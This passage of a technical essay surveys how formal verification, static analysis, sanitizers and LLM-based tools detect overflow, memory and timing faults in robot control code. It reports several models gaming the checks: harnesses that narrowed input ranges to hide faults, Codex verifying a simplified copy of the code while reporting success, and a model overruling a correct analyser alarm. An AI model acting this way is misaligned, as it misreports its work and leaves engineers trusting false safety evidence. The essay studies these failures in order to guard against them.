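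Defenders answer that people found these gaps because somebody had written the requirements down. A model's remark that a function "looks correct" gives a colleague much less to examine. This is a good reply to the objection about incomplete specifications, but it helps less with a mistake that everyone shares, such as a wrong belief about the scanner's unit of measurement.

Writing specifications and models also takes time and uncommon skills. Pollien and colleagues had to work out by hand how large each integer variable could become. When the automatic provers failed, they used Coq, a proof assistant that people guide step by step. Checking a model can also take too much memory. With ten robots on a larger grid, the Timed Rebeca model grew to 434,615 states, and adding more robots or longer routes exhausted the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory.

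The defence is that much of this work is optional. An engineer can prove a program free of overflow without specifying what it is for, because the C standard already defines which operations are invalid. Tools can also build some of the models. Dust, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A model-based approach to automation of formal verification of ROS 2-based systems*, filled in UPPAAL templates with data from recorded runs. For four chains of callbacks in a self-driving benchmark, they obtained upper limits of 134 to 399 milliseconds on the time from first input to final output. They still did part of the conversion for these chains by hand. The limits also depend on execution times from a recorded run, so a chain could exceed them if a callback takes longer in another run.

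Making a model match a real machine is harder. In the Timed Rebeca model, robots jump from cell to cell, so if the cells are too large, the model can miss a collision halfway between two of them. Trinh and colleagues therefore set a maximum cell size and required a robot to take more than two scan periods to cross a cell. With cells of 25.5 centimetres and a scan every 100 milliseconds, the robot must stay below 1.275 metres per second. The model does not represent slipping wheels or dirty scanners.

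Software updates can also invalidate the assumptions behind a proof. Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, describe executor behaviour that applied from 2020 to 2024, and note that the later version Jazzy has moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival. A proof that assumes the old order doesn't cover the new one. Defenders reply that engineers can at least check the assumptions they have written down. They can make the robot stop if it exceeds 1.275 metres per second, and they can update the model and rerun the checker after an upgrade. They still need tests on the physical robot to discover assumptions that nobody wrote down.

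Many commercial static analysers are not sound. To save time and avoid false alarms, they may follow a loop for only a few passes, skip functions whose source code is missing, or suppress warnings that seem unlikely. Defenders of sound analysis accept such tools for finding bugs, since one execution is enough to confirm a bug, but they give no weight to a clean report. That position is consistent, but companies that cite clean reports from unsound analysers as safety evidence can't reject a language model's clean report merely because it lacks a guarantee.

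Sound tools have the opposite weakness, raising an alarm whenever they can't rule out a fault. Suppose `i` lies between 0 and 15 and a program reads position `i + (15 - i)` of a 16-element array. The position is always 15, but an analyser that tracks only the range of each value calculates 0 to 30 and raises a false alarm. Analysers that also track how variables depend on each other can avoid this, but need more time and memory. Souyris and Delmas insist on tuning the analyser until no false alarms remain, which is realistic for the kind of program Astrée specialises in.

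Li and colleagues argue that, for software as large as the Linux kernel, an analysis that can handle the whole program leaves too many false alarms, while one precise enough to remove them is impractical. A robot builder can reduce the problem by keeping the control code small and simple. Li and colleagues also point out that precisely analysing a small part of the program is often enough to dismiss a warning. In their tool, EVIDENT, a language model prepares that part and a sound analyser checks whether the warning can be dismissed.

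## The case for letting the model propose and a checker decide

EVIDENT takes a middle position between trusting a model's review and doing without one. People who hold this view accept that a model's opinion cannot show code to be safe. But a model can supply information a static analyser lacks, such as how the rest of the program calls a function, what the function is probably for, and which inputs would make a good test. So the model drafts this material, and a test, an analyser or a prover gives the verdict. Anyone who doubts the verdict can read the draft and rerun the checker.

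Checking is easy when the model reports a fault. If it flags the clock fault in `drive`, it can write a test that sets the clock to 2,147,483,000 and runs one cycle with the compiler's overflow check switched on. If the check reports an overflow, the fault is real, even if the model's explanation was muddled. If the check reports nothing, the team has lost a few minutes.

Dismissing a fault is harder than confirming one, because the checker has to cover every execution. Li and colleagues built EVIDENT to dismiss faults.

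### From a warning to a verdict

The audio driver behind the `store` example shows what an analyser needs. The driver function makes little sense alone, because the Linux kernel's sound framework calls it through a pointer and passes it objects that other code has set up. EVIDENT has a model look up the relevant definitions and write a small C program, called a harness, that builds those objects and calls the function. For the simplified `store`, the harness could be this short:

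```c
int main(void)
{
    long input[128];

    for (int i = 0; i < 128; i++)
        input[i] = abstract_value(input[i]);  /* any 64-bit number */
    store(input);
}
```

EVIDENT provides `abstract_value`, which makes Eva, Frama-C's abstract-interpretation analyser, cover every number the variable's type allows. One of them is −4,294,967,279, which gets past the guard and triggers the bug. Truncating it to 32 bits effectively adds 2³², giving 17. Eva's ranges include this case, so it raises an alarm and the warning stands.

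A harness can hide the fault by being too reasonable. A model that has read the guard might decide that the first input normally lies between 0 and 16, and write this instead:

```c
    input[0] = Frama_C_interval(0, 16);
```

Now `i` never exceeds 15, and Eva reports no errors. Its result holds for the harness but not for the driver. Li and colleagues point out that this differs from the usual arrangement, in which a checker rejects a bad proposal. Here the proposal is the program that Eva analyses, and Eva cannot detect what the model left out.

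EVIDENT checks the harness before it accepts a clean result. The first check requires the model's code to give numeric inputs their full range, and confirms that this range is intact when the driver function starts. One model had set an index correctly, then added a line that returned early if the index was too large, which removed the dangerous values.

The second check confirms that Eva reached the line in the warning. In another harness, the model had built an object with the wrong layout. Eva stopped at an invalid access before reaching the line, so it raised no alarm there. The third check looks for skipped parts of the path that the original analyser reported. One harness left a function pointer empty, so the driver took a fallback route that reached the right line but missed part of that path.

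When a check fails, the model receives the details and tries again, up to a limit. Eva analyses an accepted harness quickly at first and then, if time allows, more precisely. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules out the reported error. If Eva can't, or the model never produces an acceptable harness, a person still has to look at the warning. With GPT-5.5, each attempt cost about 50 cents in model use, and a case took about ten minutes.

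Compiling the real code also removes some guesswork. In one case, the suspicious line could run only if a helper function returned true. The source contained two versions of that helper, and the build settings selected the one that always returns false. Eva analyzed only that version and could rule out the branch, whereas a model reading the source would have had to find the setting and apply it.

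### Two hundred driver warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real faults and 160 false alarms. With four different models writing the harnesses, it dismissed between 48.8 and 63.8 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real faults.

They compared it with two systems in which the model decides. BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, leads a model through the code step by step. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could search the complete kernel source and could abstain. A second version of Codex was told to prioritize avoiding misses. The last row of the table is simple arithmetic, added for comparison.

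| Method, with GPT-5.5 | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real faults dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Dismiss every warning unread | 160 | 40 | 80.0% |

The systems in which the model decides were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than EVIDENT, but they missed 27.5 to 45.0 per cent of the real faults. Accuracy obscures this because it gives a discarded fault the same weight as a false alarm left for a person to check. The list had four times as many false alarms as faults, so discarding all of it would have been more accurate than any system in the test.

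For a robot, missing a real fault is much worse than raising a false alarm. A team that let BugLens decide would have had 25 fewer false alarms to read than with EVIDENT, but would have missed 14 real faults. Those faults would also be harder to find later, because they would be recorded as already investigated.

One in five of the original warnings was real. Of the 142 that Codex dismissed, 18 were real, or about one in eight. A dismissed warning was therefore little more than a third less likely to be real, which is far too little to justify an engineer closing it. Telling Codex to be careful helped, but 11 of its 134 dismissals were still wrong.

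Li and colleagues then tested which of EVIDENT's restrictions mattered. When they let GPT-5.5 choose the input values and switched off the checks, Eva dismissed nine real faults, eight of them because the model had made a range too narrow. Restoring full ranges reduced the number of dismissed faults to one, and restoring the checks caught that one. Most of the protection therefore came from the simple rule of using full input ranges.

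In one variant, GPT-5.5 received the finished harnesses and Eva's results and made the final decision. It dismissed four real faults but raised four fewer false alarms than Eva. It misapplied C's integer rules in three of the four misses, and in the fourth it overruled Eva's alarm because the operation looked safe. A model can reject a checker's correct result, so which one makes the final decision matters as much as having a checker.

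### What the checks leave open

These checks don't prove that a harness preserves the fault. Li and colleagues say so, and describe the checks as aimed at mistakes they had seen models make, so other mistakes could get through. For example, a robot function might always read the twentieth value of a laser scan, though some callers pass only 16 readings. If a model built a harness with room for 360, the access would look safe even if every number in the harness had its full range and Eva reached the right line by the right path.

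The test also gives less assurance than its record of no misses among 40 real faults might suggest. A single analyser reported 39 of those faults, in the kernel's sound drivers and its drivers for a common chip-to-chip connection. The researchers developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a model they didn't use in the final comparison. Even in a more varied sample, checks that miss several per cent of real faults could catch all 40 by chance.

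A second complaint is that EVIDENT leaves too much work for people. With GPT-5.5, a person still had to review 98 of the 200 warnings. Among the 58 false alarms in that group, the most common problems were that Eva wasn't precise enough (22 cases) and that the harness used simplified stand-ins for functions the driver calls (21). Weaker models often failed to produce an acceptable harness. GPT-5.4 mini left 47 warnings without a result, including three real faults.

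These failures err on the side of safety, though. A poor model made EVIDENT less useful but did not make it dismiss a real fault, whereas BugLens dismissed between 4 and 17 real faults, depending on the model. Two in five of the remaining warnings are also real, twice the original share, so people may read them with more care.

The most serious objection for a robot builder is that EVIDENT can only start from a warning, so it can't find problems the first analyser never reported, such as the one with the scanner's unit in `drive`. Eva analyses C, but many ROS 2 nodes are written in C++, so a team would also need a different analyser for those nodes and new evidence that the method works with it.

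### Checking code that drew no warning

The first part of that objection applies to EVIDENT rather than to the whole approach. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) starts from a function that handles outside data, without a prior warning about it. It uses a bounded model checker, which examines every execution up to a set number of passes through each loop. Someone has to decide how much code to include, how many passes to allow, and what to assume about everything outside that code. Engineers usually do this by hand, and *AutoSOUP* cites a report from Amazon's cloud division of about 1,500 lines checked per person-month.

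A single character in those assumptions can change the result. In an example adapted from the paper, a loop fills a ten-element array, counting from 0 up to and including `n`, where `n` comes from a function outside the harness. If that function can return 10, the loop can write past the end of the array. The checker finds this error under the assumption `n <= 10` but reports that the code is safe under `n < 10`.

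AutoSOUP uses a fixed procedure to give the model one small task at a time, such as working out how to compile a file or how many passes a loop needs. Ordinary software then tests the answer, for example by confirming that the harness still calls the intended function and covers at least as much code as before.

The team put 60 known vulnerabilities back into three operating systems for small embedded devices (Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG). The harnesses from AutoSOUP exposed 40 of them, and Codex's harnesses, written without this guidance, exposed 17. Only 31.6 per cent of Codex's harnesses were valid. Codex often couldn't get the real code to compile or the check to finish, so it wrote a simpler copy of the code and verified the copy instead. An engineer who saw only the word "successful" could easily have missed the substitution.

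The team also confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities by reviewing some of AutoSOUP's reports. On average, a harness took a little over two hours and $3 to produce. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) describes 73 harnesses written by a systematic manual method for four embedded operating systems. Those harnesses exposed 19 new defects.

The model still has to judge whether the checker's assumptions are justified. When the checker finds a violation, a model suggests an assumption that would rule it out, and a model then reads the calling code to see whether the assumption holds. If it misreads a caller, the assumption can hide a real fault. But the assumption is written down in a harness of about 34 lines, so a colleague can compare it with the callers without studying the whole component.

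The method does not cover the unprotected `stop` flag. Amusuo and colleagues exclude code in which threads share memory and may race, because their checker assumes that steps run in a fixed order.

### Letting the model write the specification

Models can also write the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that deductive verification needs, which removes much of the labour that made the method so expensive. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns an agent to every function in a program. Each agent guesses what the functions it calls will guarantee, writes conditions for its own function, and submits them to Frama-C's prover. If two agents' conditions conflict, the agents revise them until the conditions agree.

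*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a 20,000-line program that reads security certificates, this approach ruled out nearly all potential run-time errors within hours, whereas verifying the program by hand had taken five months. A person still has to examine the remaining operations, but that is much less work than starting from nothing.

A prover's approval means little if the annotation is true but nearly trivial. For example, the statement that a loop counter never goes below zero will pass for thousands of programs. Ma and colleagues measured this by comparing their system's annotations with specifications written by trained doctoral students. With GPT-5, about 97 per cent of the annotations were correct on average, but they covered only 76 per cent of what the students had specified. Coverage was 42 per cent on a file of rotation arithmetic from a quadcopter, the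 closest thing to robot code in the set.

SpecSyn needed an extra test to reach even that figure. It makes small edits that change the program's behaviour, then runs the prover again. If the annotations still pass, they were too vague to rule out the changed behaviour, and the model has to write stronger ones. Without this step, coverage on the quadcopter file fell to 19 per cent. In a separate trial with 1,421 properties to prove, most of them from real programs, SpecSyn's annotations were enough for 1,022. Codex, which could run the prover without limit, managed 883.

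Annotations can also be too demanding. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a function that averages the numbers in an array. When asked for a complete contract, a model required the array to have at least one element, which prevents division by zero, but did not account for possible overflow in the sum. The prover detected this omission. With a better prompt, the model added a limit on the inputs and the proof succeeded.

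That limit is useful only if the callers stay within it. Adding preconditions is an easy way to make a proof succeed, and a precondition that can never be met would make any function pass. If a caller is part of the same proof, the prover checks that it meets the condition. When the values come from a sensor, the condition is a claim about hardware that no prover can confirm.

Results for model-written specifications also vary a good deal with the tool. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models largely struggled to write specifications that VeriFast, a verifier for C, could process and use. The paper recommends feeding the verifier's error messages back to the model, as the more successful systems do. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026), annotations from fixed rules were more reliable than those from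 models, particularly for safety-related properties. A team that only wants protection against overflow may therefore not need a model to write its annotations.

The arrangement is strongest when people write the statement and the model writes only the proof. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a coding agent proved all 4,257 targeted statements in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs. The surrounding software accepted a proof only if it passed the proof assistant's kernel, the small core that checks each step. Nobody needs to trust or read such a proof, because the agent did not influence what was being proved. People must read any harness or specification the model writes, because it helps determine what gets checked.

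It also matters where the model gets the specification. Suppose it reads `drive` and writes that the speed must not exceed 250 whenever `scanner_distance()` is below 1.5. The proof succeeds because the annotation repeats the mistake in the code. SpecSyn's test would not help, since it would count the corrected program as another altered version the annotation should reject. If the model instead takes the unit from the scanner's manual and the distance from the safety requirements, it will write 1,500 millimetres. The proof then fails for a person standing one metre away, which gives the engineer a specific input to try on the robot.

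## Undefined behaviour and memory errors: how well models detect them

A checker can make up for a model's mistakes, but it has more to make up for if the model is often wrong. A model's error rate is easiest to measure on undefined behaviour. Researchers can give the model code from before a known fault was fixed and see whether it finds the fault, and they don't need to know what the program is for.

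Warning triage needs separate treatment, because a model can do well at it and still be bad at finding faults in unmarked code.

### What compilers, analysers and sanitizers catch

Besides compilers and static analysers, teams use sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler adds to a program to report faults as they happen. AddressSanitizer checks for invalid memory accesses, MemorySanitizer for uses of uninitialised memory, and UBSan (UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer) for many other undefined operations. The table gives a rough picture for six common faults.

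| Fault | Example on a robot | Compiler warnings | Static analysers | Sanitizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow | adding a delay to a clock near its limit | mostly constants | tools that track value ranges | UBSan |
| Out-of-bounds access | a laser scan shorter than expected | mostly constant positions | many cases | AddressSanitizer |
| Use after free | a callback keeps a pointer to an old map | simple cases | cases where the tool can follow the pointer | AddressSanitizer |
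| Uninitialised read | a sensor read fails and leaves its result unset | many local variables | many local variables | MemorySanitizer |
| Invalid shift | `1 << 32` with a 32-bit `int` | constants | tools that track value ranges | UBSan |
| Aliasing violation | reading four bytes of a packet through a `float` pointer | some casts | rule checkers that forbid the cast | none of these three; Clang's newer TypeSanitizer |

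A sanitizer report is very good evidence that a fault is real, but a sanitizer checks only the inputs a program is run on. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of C++ code written by people and by models, ran AddressSanitizer and UBSan on a fixed set of test inputs for each program, so an array overflow that occurs only on other inputs would go undetected.

Small controllers also rarely have the memory for AddressSanitizer, so teams often run the code on a PC instead, where the same fault can look different. Suppose a function switches on an output channel:

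```c
void enable(int channel)
{
    active |= 1 << channel;
}
```

With channel 32, a typical PC processor uses only the lowest five bits of the shift count, so it shifts by zero and switches on channel 0. A 32-bit ARM chip typically produces zero and switches on no channel. UBSan would report the shift on the PC, but only if a test used channel 32.

Static analysers need no test inputs, and they look for very different things. Clang's analyser checks by default for division by zero, null pointers and uninitialised variables, but its checks for out-of-bounds access in string functions are still experimental, according to *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026). Rule engines such as Semgrep and CodeQL search for code that matches a known bad pattern. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) notes that these engines don't check whether the program can reach the code they flag.

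Ordinary analysers have performed poorly in tests. *MallocSan* (2026) cites a detection rate of 25.67 per cent for the best configuration on the Toyota ITC benchmark, a collection of C test programs with planted defects. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation in which leading analysers missed 47 to 80 per cent of known C vulnerabilities, depending on how the evaluators counted. A model therefore doesn't have to be very reliable to find faults that a team's existing analyser has missed.

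Some of these misses come from a lack of knowledge about the project. Many C programs allocate memory through custom functions that an analyser doesn't recognise. In *Finding Memory Leaks in C/C++ Programs via Neuro-Symbolic Augmented Static Analysis* (2026), the analyser Infer found three leaks by itself and 31 after a model had described the projects' memory functions and a logic solver had checked the descriptions. A leak isn't undefined behaviour, but a controller that leaks a little in every cycle will eventually run out of memory.

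### Why a familiar pattern isn't enough

A model can identify `1 << channel` as possibly undefined, but whether it is undefined in a particular program depends on the values `channel` can take. If a configuration file numbers the channels from 0 to 15, the line is correct. If someone adds a board with channel 32, the same line becomes a fault, even though the function that contains it, `enable`, has not changed. A model given only this function cannot determine the range, so it may report a fault in correct code or miss a real one.

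Types cause the same difficulty. Li and colleagues motivated EVIDENT with an Android driver in which the guard looked sufficient because the value's 64-bit type was declared in another file. Giving the model the whole project helps only if the model looks up the right declaration and applies C's conversion rules correctly.

### Finding faults in unmarked code

Early tests understated how hard it is for models to detect undefined behaviour and memory errors. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 and LLaMA 4 on short C++ snippets of the kind that beginners write. The models recognised nearly all the faults, including memory freed twice and memory used after it was freed, but they did worse on large production code. These models are now old, though the difference between snippets and real projects still affects results in newer tests.

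Hou and colleagues ran a much harder test on 100 C and C++ projects from CyberGym, a benchmark of past vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each project had one known memory fault. The agents were told which file contained the fault, but not what the fault was. A find counted only if the agent produced an input that made a sanitizer report the fault when the researchers reran it.

| System | Models | Known faults found (of 100) | Known faults missed | Faults claimed | Invalid claims |
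|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorcar | Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 69 | 43 | 28% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 39 | 61 | 97 | 60% |
| Claude Code | mostly Claude Opus 4.7 | 53 | 47 | 107 | 49% |
| Revelio | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 31 | 175 | 0% |

Revelio, the researchers' own system, did best with cheaper models. One model reads each file several times, looking at the whole file, at unchecked arguments, and at each function separately. Software and further model calls then remove duplicates and rank the suspected faults, and a stronger model tries to build an input that triggers each of the top-ranked ones. Revelio reports a fault only if a sanitizer confirms it, which is why none of its claims were invalid.

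The general coding agents also received a description of this procedure, but nothing forced them to follow it. In a smaller comparison that used only Sonnet 4.6, Hou and colleagues tried three increasingly detailed prompts, and the model found 60 per cent of the known faults with each. It found 80 per cent when software enforced the procedure. A team that asks a chatbot to "review this file for memory errors" should therefore not expect Revelio's results, even with a better model.

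The table slightly overstates Revelio's advantage over the other agents. The costs per fault were similar, but Revelio found many more faults, so its total cost comes to about $1,590, compared with about $890 for Claude Code and $350 for Codex. The other agents might have found more if something had made them keep looking. The test also counts a correct description of a fault as invalid if the agent couldn't produce a working input, though a human reviewer could still have used it.

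Memorised answers probably don't explain the scores. Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with web search switched off, using ten vulnerabilities that became public after all the models were released, and the ranking was consistent. All of these models now have successors, so the miss rates may be lower today. But the best system missed 31 out of 100 cases even when given the right file, which is far too many for a clean report to count as evidence of safety.

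The same system, Revelio, looks much better as an extra reviewer. It ran on seven complete projects that automated tools had been fuzzing for five to eight years, feeding them many variations of input in search of crashes. Revelio found 19 new vulnerabilities for about $300. Seven were integer overflows, including two shifts by an invalid amount. One fault in OpenEXR, an image library, had been in the code for ten years. The code read a length from the start of a text entry without checking that the entry was long enough to contain one. To reach that line, a fuzzer would have had to build an almost valid image file by chance, whereas a model could read the code and work out what the file had to contain.

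Models can make few invalid claims even without a sanitizer, at least on some code. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), agents audited Rust code that connects to C and C++ libraries, and almost none of their reports were false. But several audits together found more bugs than any single one, so a run that produces accurate reports may still miss bugs.

### Faults without an attacker

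Security research leaves out some faults that matter to robot builders. Hou and colleagues sought vulnerabilities that an outsider can trigger, so Revelio discards suspected faults that depend on a caller misusing a function. They also set aside 16 null-pointer faults in the seven projects as having little effect on security. In a robot, a null-pointer fault can crash the process that runs the control loop, and whether the arm then stops safely depends on the rest of the system.

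The clock fault in `drive` can also occur without an attacker. Triggering it takes either 25 days or a test program that can set the clock. Revelio relies on the test programs that a project already has, but a robotics team could write one for each callback and control routine, with sensor readings and the time as inputs. That would be useful, but Revelio's published miss rate would then no longer apply to the team's setup.

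No published study appears to have measured how many memory errors or other undefined behaviours a model finds in robot control code. AutoSOUP's test on three embedded operating systems is more relevant than tests on image libraries, but it measured harnesses for a checker, and operating systems differ from motion controllers. Robot code does more arithmetic on physical quantities and parses fewer complicated files, so miss rates could be higher or lower.

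### Models and verifiers on the same programs

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) allows a more direct comparison with analysis tools because it uses tasks from the International Competition on Software Verification. Each task is to determine whether a C program is free of a given kind of fault, such as invalid memory access, leaks or integer overflow. The models started with functions that call no others and worked up to their callers. They wrote a plain-language summary of what each function required and did, and used these summaries when analysing its callers. The results for the three conventional verifiers come from the competition's reports.

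| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,428 | 358 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,391 | 395 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 2,539 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 2,483 | 2 | 301 |
| UAutomizer | 1,891 | 0 | 895 |

Sonnet was wrong on about one program in eight. It gave a verdict on every program, so an engineer couldn't tell from the verdicts alone which 358 were wrong. CPAchecker was undecided on 247 programs, and an engineer would know that those still needed attention.

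The paper doesn't make clear how many of Sonnet's errors were missed faults, because it uses "positive" in two ways. One sentence defines a positive as a program that has the desired property, but the discussion and the scoring formula treat a positive as a fault. If a positive is a fault, which fits the competition's rules, Sonnet missed only four faults and raised 354 false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed 165 and raised 230. If a positive is a program that has the desired property, each model's two counts are swapped, and Sonnet would have passed 354 faulty programs.

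The formula gives one point for a fault found and two for a program correctly passed. It subtracts 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a miss, and an undecided program scores zero. With the second reading, Sonnet scores −2,198 and CPAchecker 3,904. Even UAutomizer, which was undecided on almost a third of the programs, scores 3,162. These weights suit someone who wants a proof. A team looking for bugs might still prefer Sonnet, because it misses almost no faults and the team would be willing to check some false alarms.

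The programs also suit the verifiers, because each is self-contained C and the verifiers' developers know this kind of task well. CPAchecker might not be able to process a ROS 2 node in C++ with large libraries and several threads, while a model will always produce some answer. Sonnet was wrong in 255 of 828 cases on programs with linked lists and similar structures, where CPAchecker was undecided 246 times. The published totals don't show how Sonnet did on those 246 cases, where a team would most want its help.

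The summaries helped models carry facts from one function to another. Compared with reading the whole program at once, they cut the misses of Qwen3.5 27B, a small open model, from 218 to 97, again on the second reading. For Sonnet on data structures, misses fell from 13 to six, but false alarms rose from 110 to 206. Li and Song warn that a summary that omits a condition can pass the mistake on to every caller.

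Other models make the opposite error and approve faulty code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested models on questions about memory safety, overflow and other properties. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most of the models largely stopped detecting violations but still passed correct programs. Many control files are at least that long. A team using such a model would see few false alarms and might think it was reviewing well, when it was approving nearly everything.

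### Sorting an analyser's warnings

The best industrial evidence on warning triage comes from Tencent, the Chinese internet company. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 warnings about null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero from the company's advertising software, most of it C and C++. Tencent's developers and reviewers had judged each warning in up to two rounds, taking 10 to 20 minutes per warning, and found 105 real faults and 328 false alarms.

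The study compared several methods, each with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged every warning three times, and the majority verdict counted. With a simple prompt, accuracy was 40 to 55 per cent. The best method, LLM4PFA, first uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspicious line. A model then looks up other code as needed and works out whether all those conditions can hold together. This raised accuracy to 93 or 94 per cent with every model.

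The models differed much more in how many real faults they missed. Of the 105 real faults, Claude Opus 4 recognised 88 per cent and dismissed about 13, while GPT-4o recognised only 75 per cent and dismissed about 26. Tencent expects at least 90 per cent. Two setups reached that figure, both using plain models told to reason step by step, but they removed only about a quarter of the false alarms.

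With Claude Opus 4, about one in 25 of the warnings that LLM4PFA dismissed was real, compared with almost one in four of the original list. Du and colleagues conclude that the method could replace at least one round of manual review. That is reasonable for advertising software, but 13 real faults marked as harmless would be hard to accept in a robot, especially since the data left out warnings that reviewers couldn't agree on or that lacked the necessary context, which are likely to be harder to judge.

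Where every method failed, the function containing the warning was on average about 96 lines longer and had 21 more conditional statements than functions in the whole set. A long state machine that decides when a robot arm may move resembles these cases more than the easy ones. Models did best on division by zero, where the faults look much alike, and worst on null pointers.

A safer use of the same results is to leave every warning open and attach the model's explanation. Du and colleagues found that explanations cut the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three, and that even partly wrong explanations helped people find the problem faster. An engineer who knows that the model tends to dismiss warnings may still read too quickly, but the real faults remain on the list.

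*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reports better figures, though for different code. Its method gives a model the path that CodeQL traced from an untrusted input to the suspicious line, together with a short guide to the suspected type of weakness. On 58 warnings from seven open-source projects, GPT-5 had a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 91.4 per cent.

GPT-5's reported recall corresponds to 32 of the 35 false alarms, so it is the share of false alarms that the model removed, although the paper describes recall as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities. The precision then means that GPT-5 dismissed none of the 23 real faults. The smaller model gpt-oss-20b removed one more false alarm, but its precision of 86.8 per cent implies that it also dismissed five real faults.

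All the ZeroFalse code was Java, and most of the weaknesses were flaws such as database commands built from user input. Java defines the result of integer overflow and checks array positions while the program runs, so ZeroFalse did not test whether models know C's undefined operations. *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance* (Saher, 2026) did not test this either. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 85 of 95 planted weaknesses, and the analyser SonarQube found 11. Both studies do show that models can follow data through a program.

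### Checking MISRA rules

Many undefined operations also violate MISRA rules, so a model that could check the rules reliably would be useful. Most studies of models and MISRA test only whether the code a model writes complies, but Umer included a small test that is closer to review. He asked the five chatbots to find and fix all violations of selected rules in a complete program, and compared the outcome with the analyser PC-lint Plus. Only ChatGPT consistently succeeded, while the others fixed only some of the violations.

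The programs in the study were only 52 to 69 lines long, and the prompts focused on selected rules. A reviewer of a real controller has to apply the whole rule set to thousands of lines. No published study appears to have measured how many violations a current model finds under those conditions, or how many it reports falsely.

For most rules there is also little reason to use a model. An analyser can determine exactly, and with the same result every time, whether a function has more than one exit or an `if` condition has the right type. Some MISRA C rules, such as the one requiring shift amounts to stay in range, are harder because no tool can decide them for every program. The guidelines also include directives, which nobody can check from the code alone. One directive requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements. A model that can read both the code and the documents might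 help there, but someone would have to establish the right answers by hand to test it, because PC-lint Plus could not serve as the reference.

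## Race conditions and timing faults: how well models detect them

A timing fault, unlike an overflow or an out-of-bounds write, may have no line that a reviewer can point to. Every statement can be correct, and the robot fails only when two pieces of code run in a particular order, which the source text doesn't show.

Take a controller that stores several yes-or-no facts in the bits of one variable. An interrupt handler sets one bit when someone presses the stop button, and the control loop sets another at the end of each cycle:

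```c
volatile uint8_t flags;      /* bit 0: stop, bit 1: cycle done */

void stop_pressed(void)      /* interrupt handler */
{
    flags |= 1;
}

void end_of_cycle(void)      /* called by the control loop */
{
    flags |= 2;
}
```

The keyword `volatile` makes the compiler read the variable afresh each time, so the loop can't keep using an old copy as it did in `drive`. But on a typical small ARM processor, `flags |= 2` still takes three instructions. The processor copies the variable into a register, sets the bit in the copy, and writes the copy back. The interrupt can arrive in between:

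| Step | Running | Action | `flags` | Loop's copy |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | control loop | copies `flags` | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | interrupt handler | sets the stop bit | 01 | 00 |
| 3 | control loop | sets the done bit in its copy | 01 | 10 |
| 4 | control loop | writes its copy back | 10 | 10 |

Step 4 erases the stop request, so the robot keeps moving. If the interrupt had come before step 1 or after step 4, both bits would have survived. If the vulnerable period lasts 30 nanoseconds and the loop repeats every ten milliseconds, a press has about one chance in 330,000 of getting lost, so testers could press the button all day without noticing the fault. The usual fix is to disable interrupts during the update or to store each bit in its own variable.

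An atomicity violation occurs when other code runs between operations that should run as one. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, too many for anyone to check by reading. The reviewer also has to know which operations must run as one. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on operating-system bugs, notes that such rules are spread across millions of lines of code and that developers rarely write them down.

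### Waiting for the wrong thing

A lock lets only one piece of code use shared data at a time. If an interrupt arrives while the main program holds a lock, and the interrupt handler needs the same lock, the handler waits for the main program to release it. But the main program can't continue until the handler returns, so the two deadlock, each waiting forever for the other.

*Interrupt-Aware Static Detection of Deadlocks in Rust Operating Systems* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two functions take the same two locks in the same order. A fixed order normally prevents deadlocks, and it does so here while the functions run as ordinary threads on different processors. But they deadlock if one runs in an interrupt handler on the processor where the other holds the first lock. A reviewer who compared the two functions would find their lock order consistent and could miss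 the deadlock.

Priority inversion delays a high-priority task. Suppose a high-priority control loop needs a lock that a low-priority logging thread holds. A medium-priority camera thread then takes the processor away from the logging thread. The control loop has to wait for the camera thread, although the two share no data. Many real-time operating systems can prevent this by temporarily raising the logging thread's priority, but the programmer may have to select a lock that supports this.

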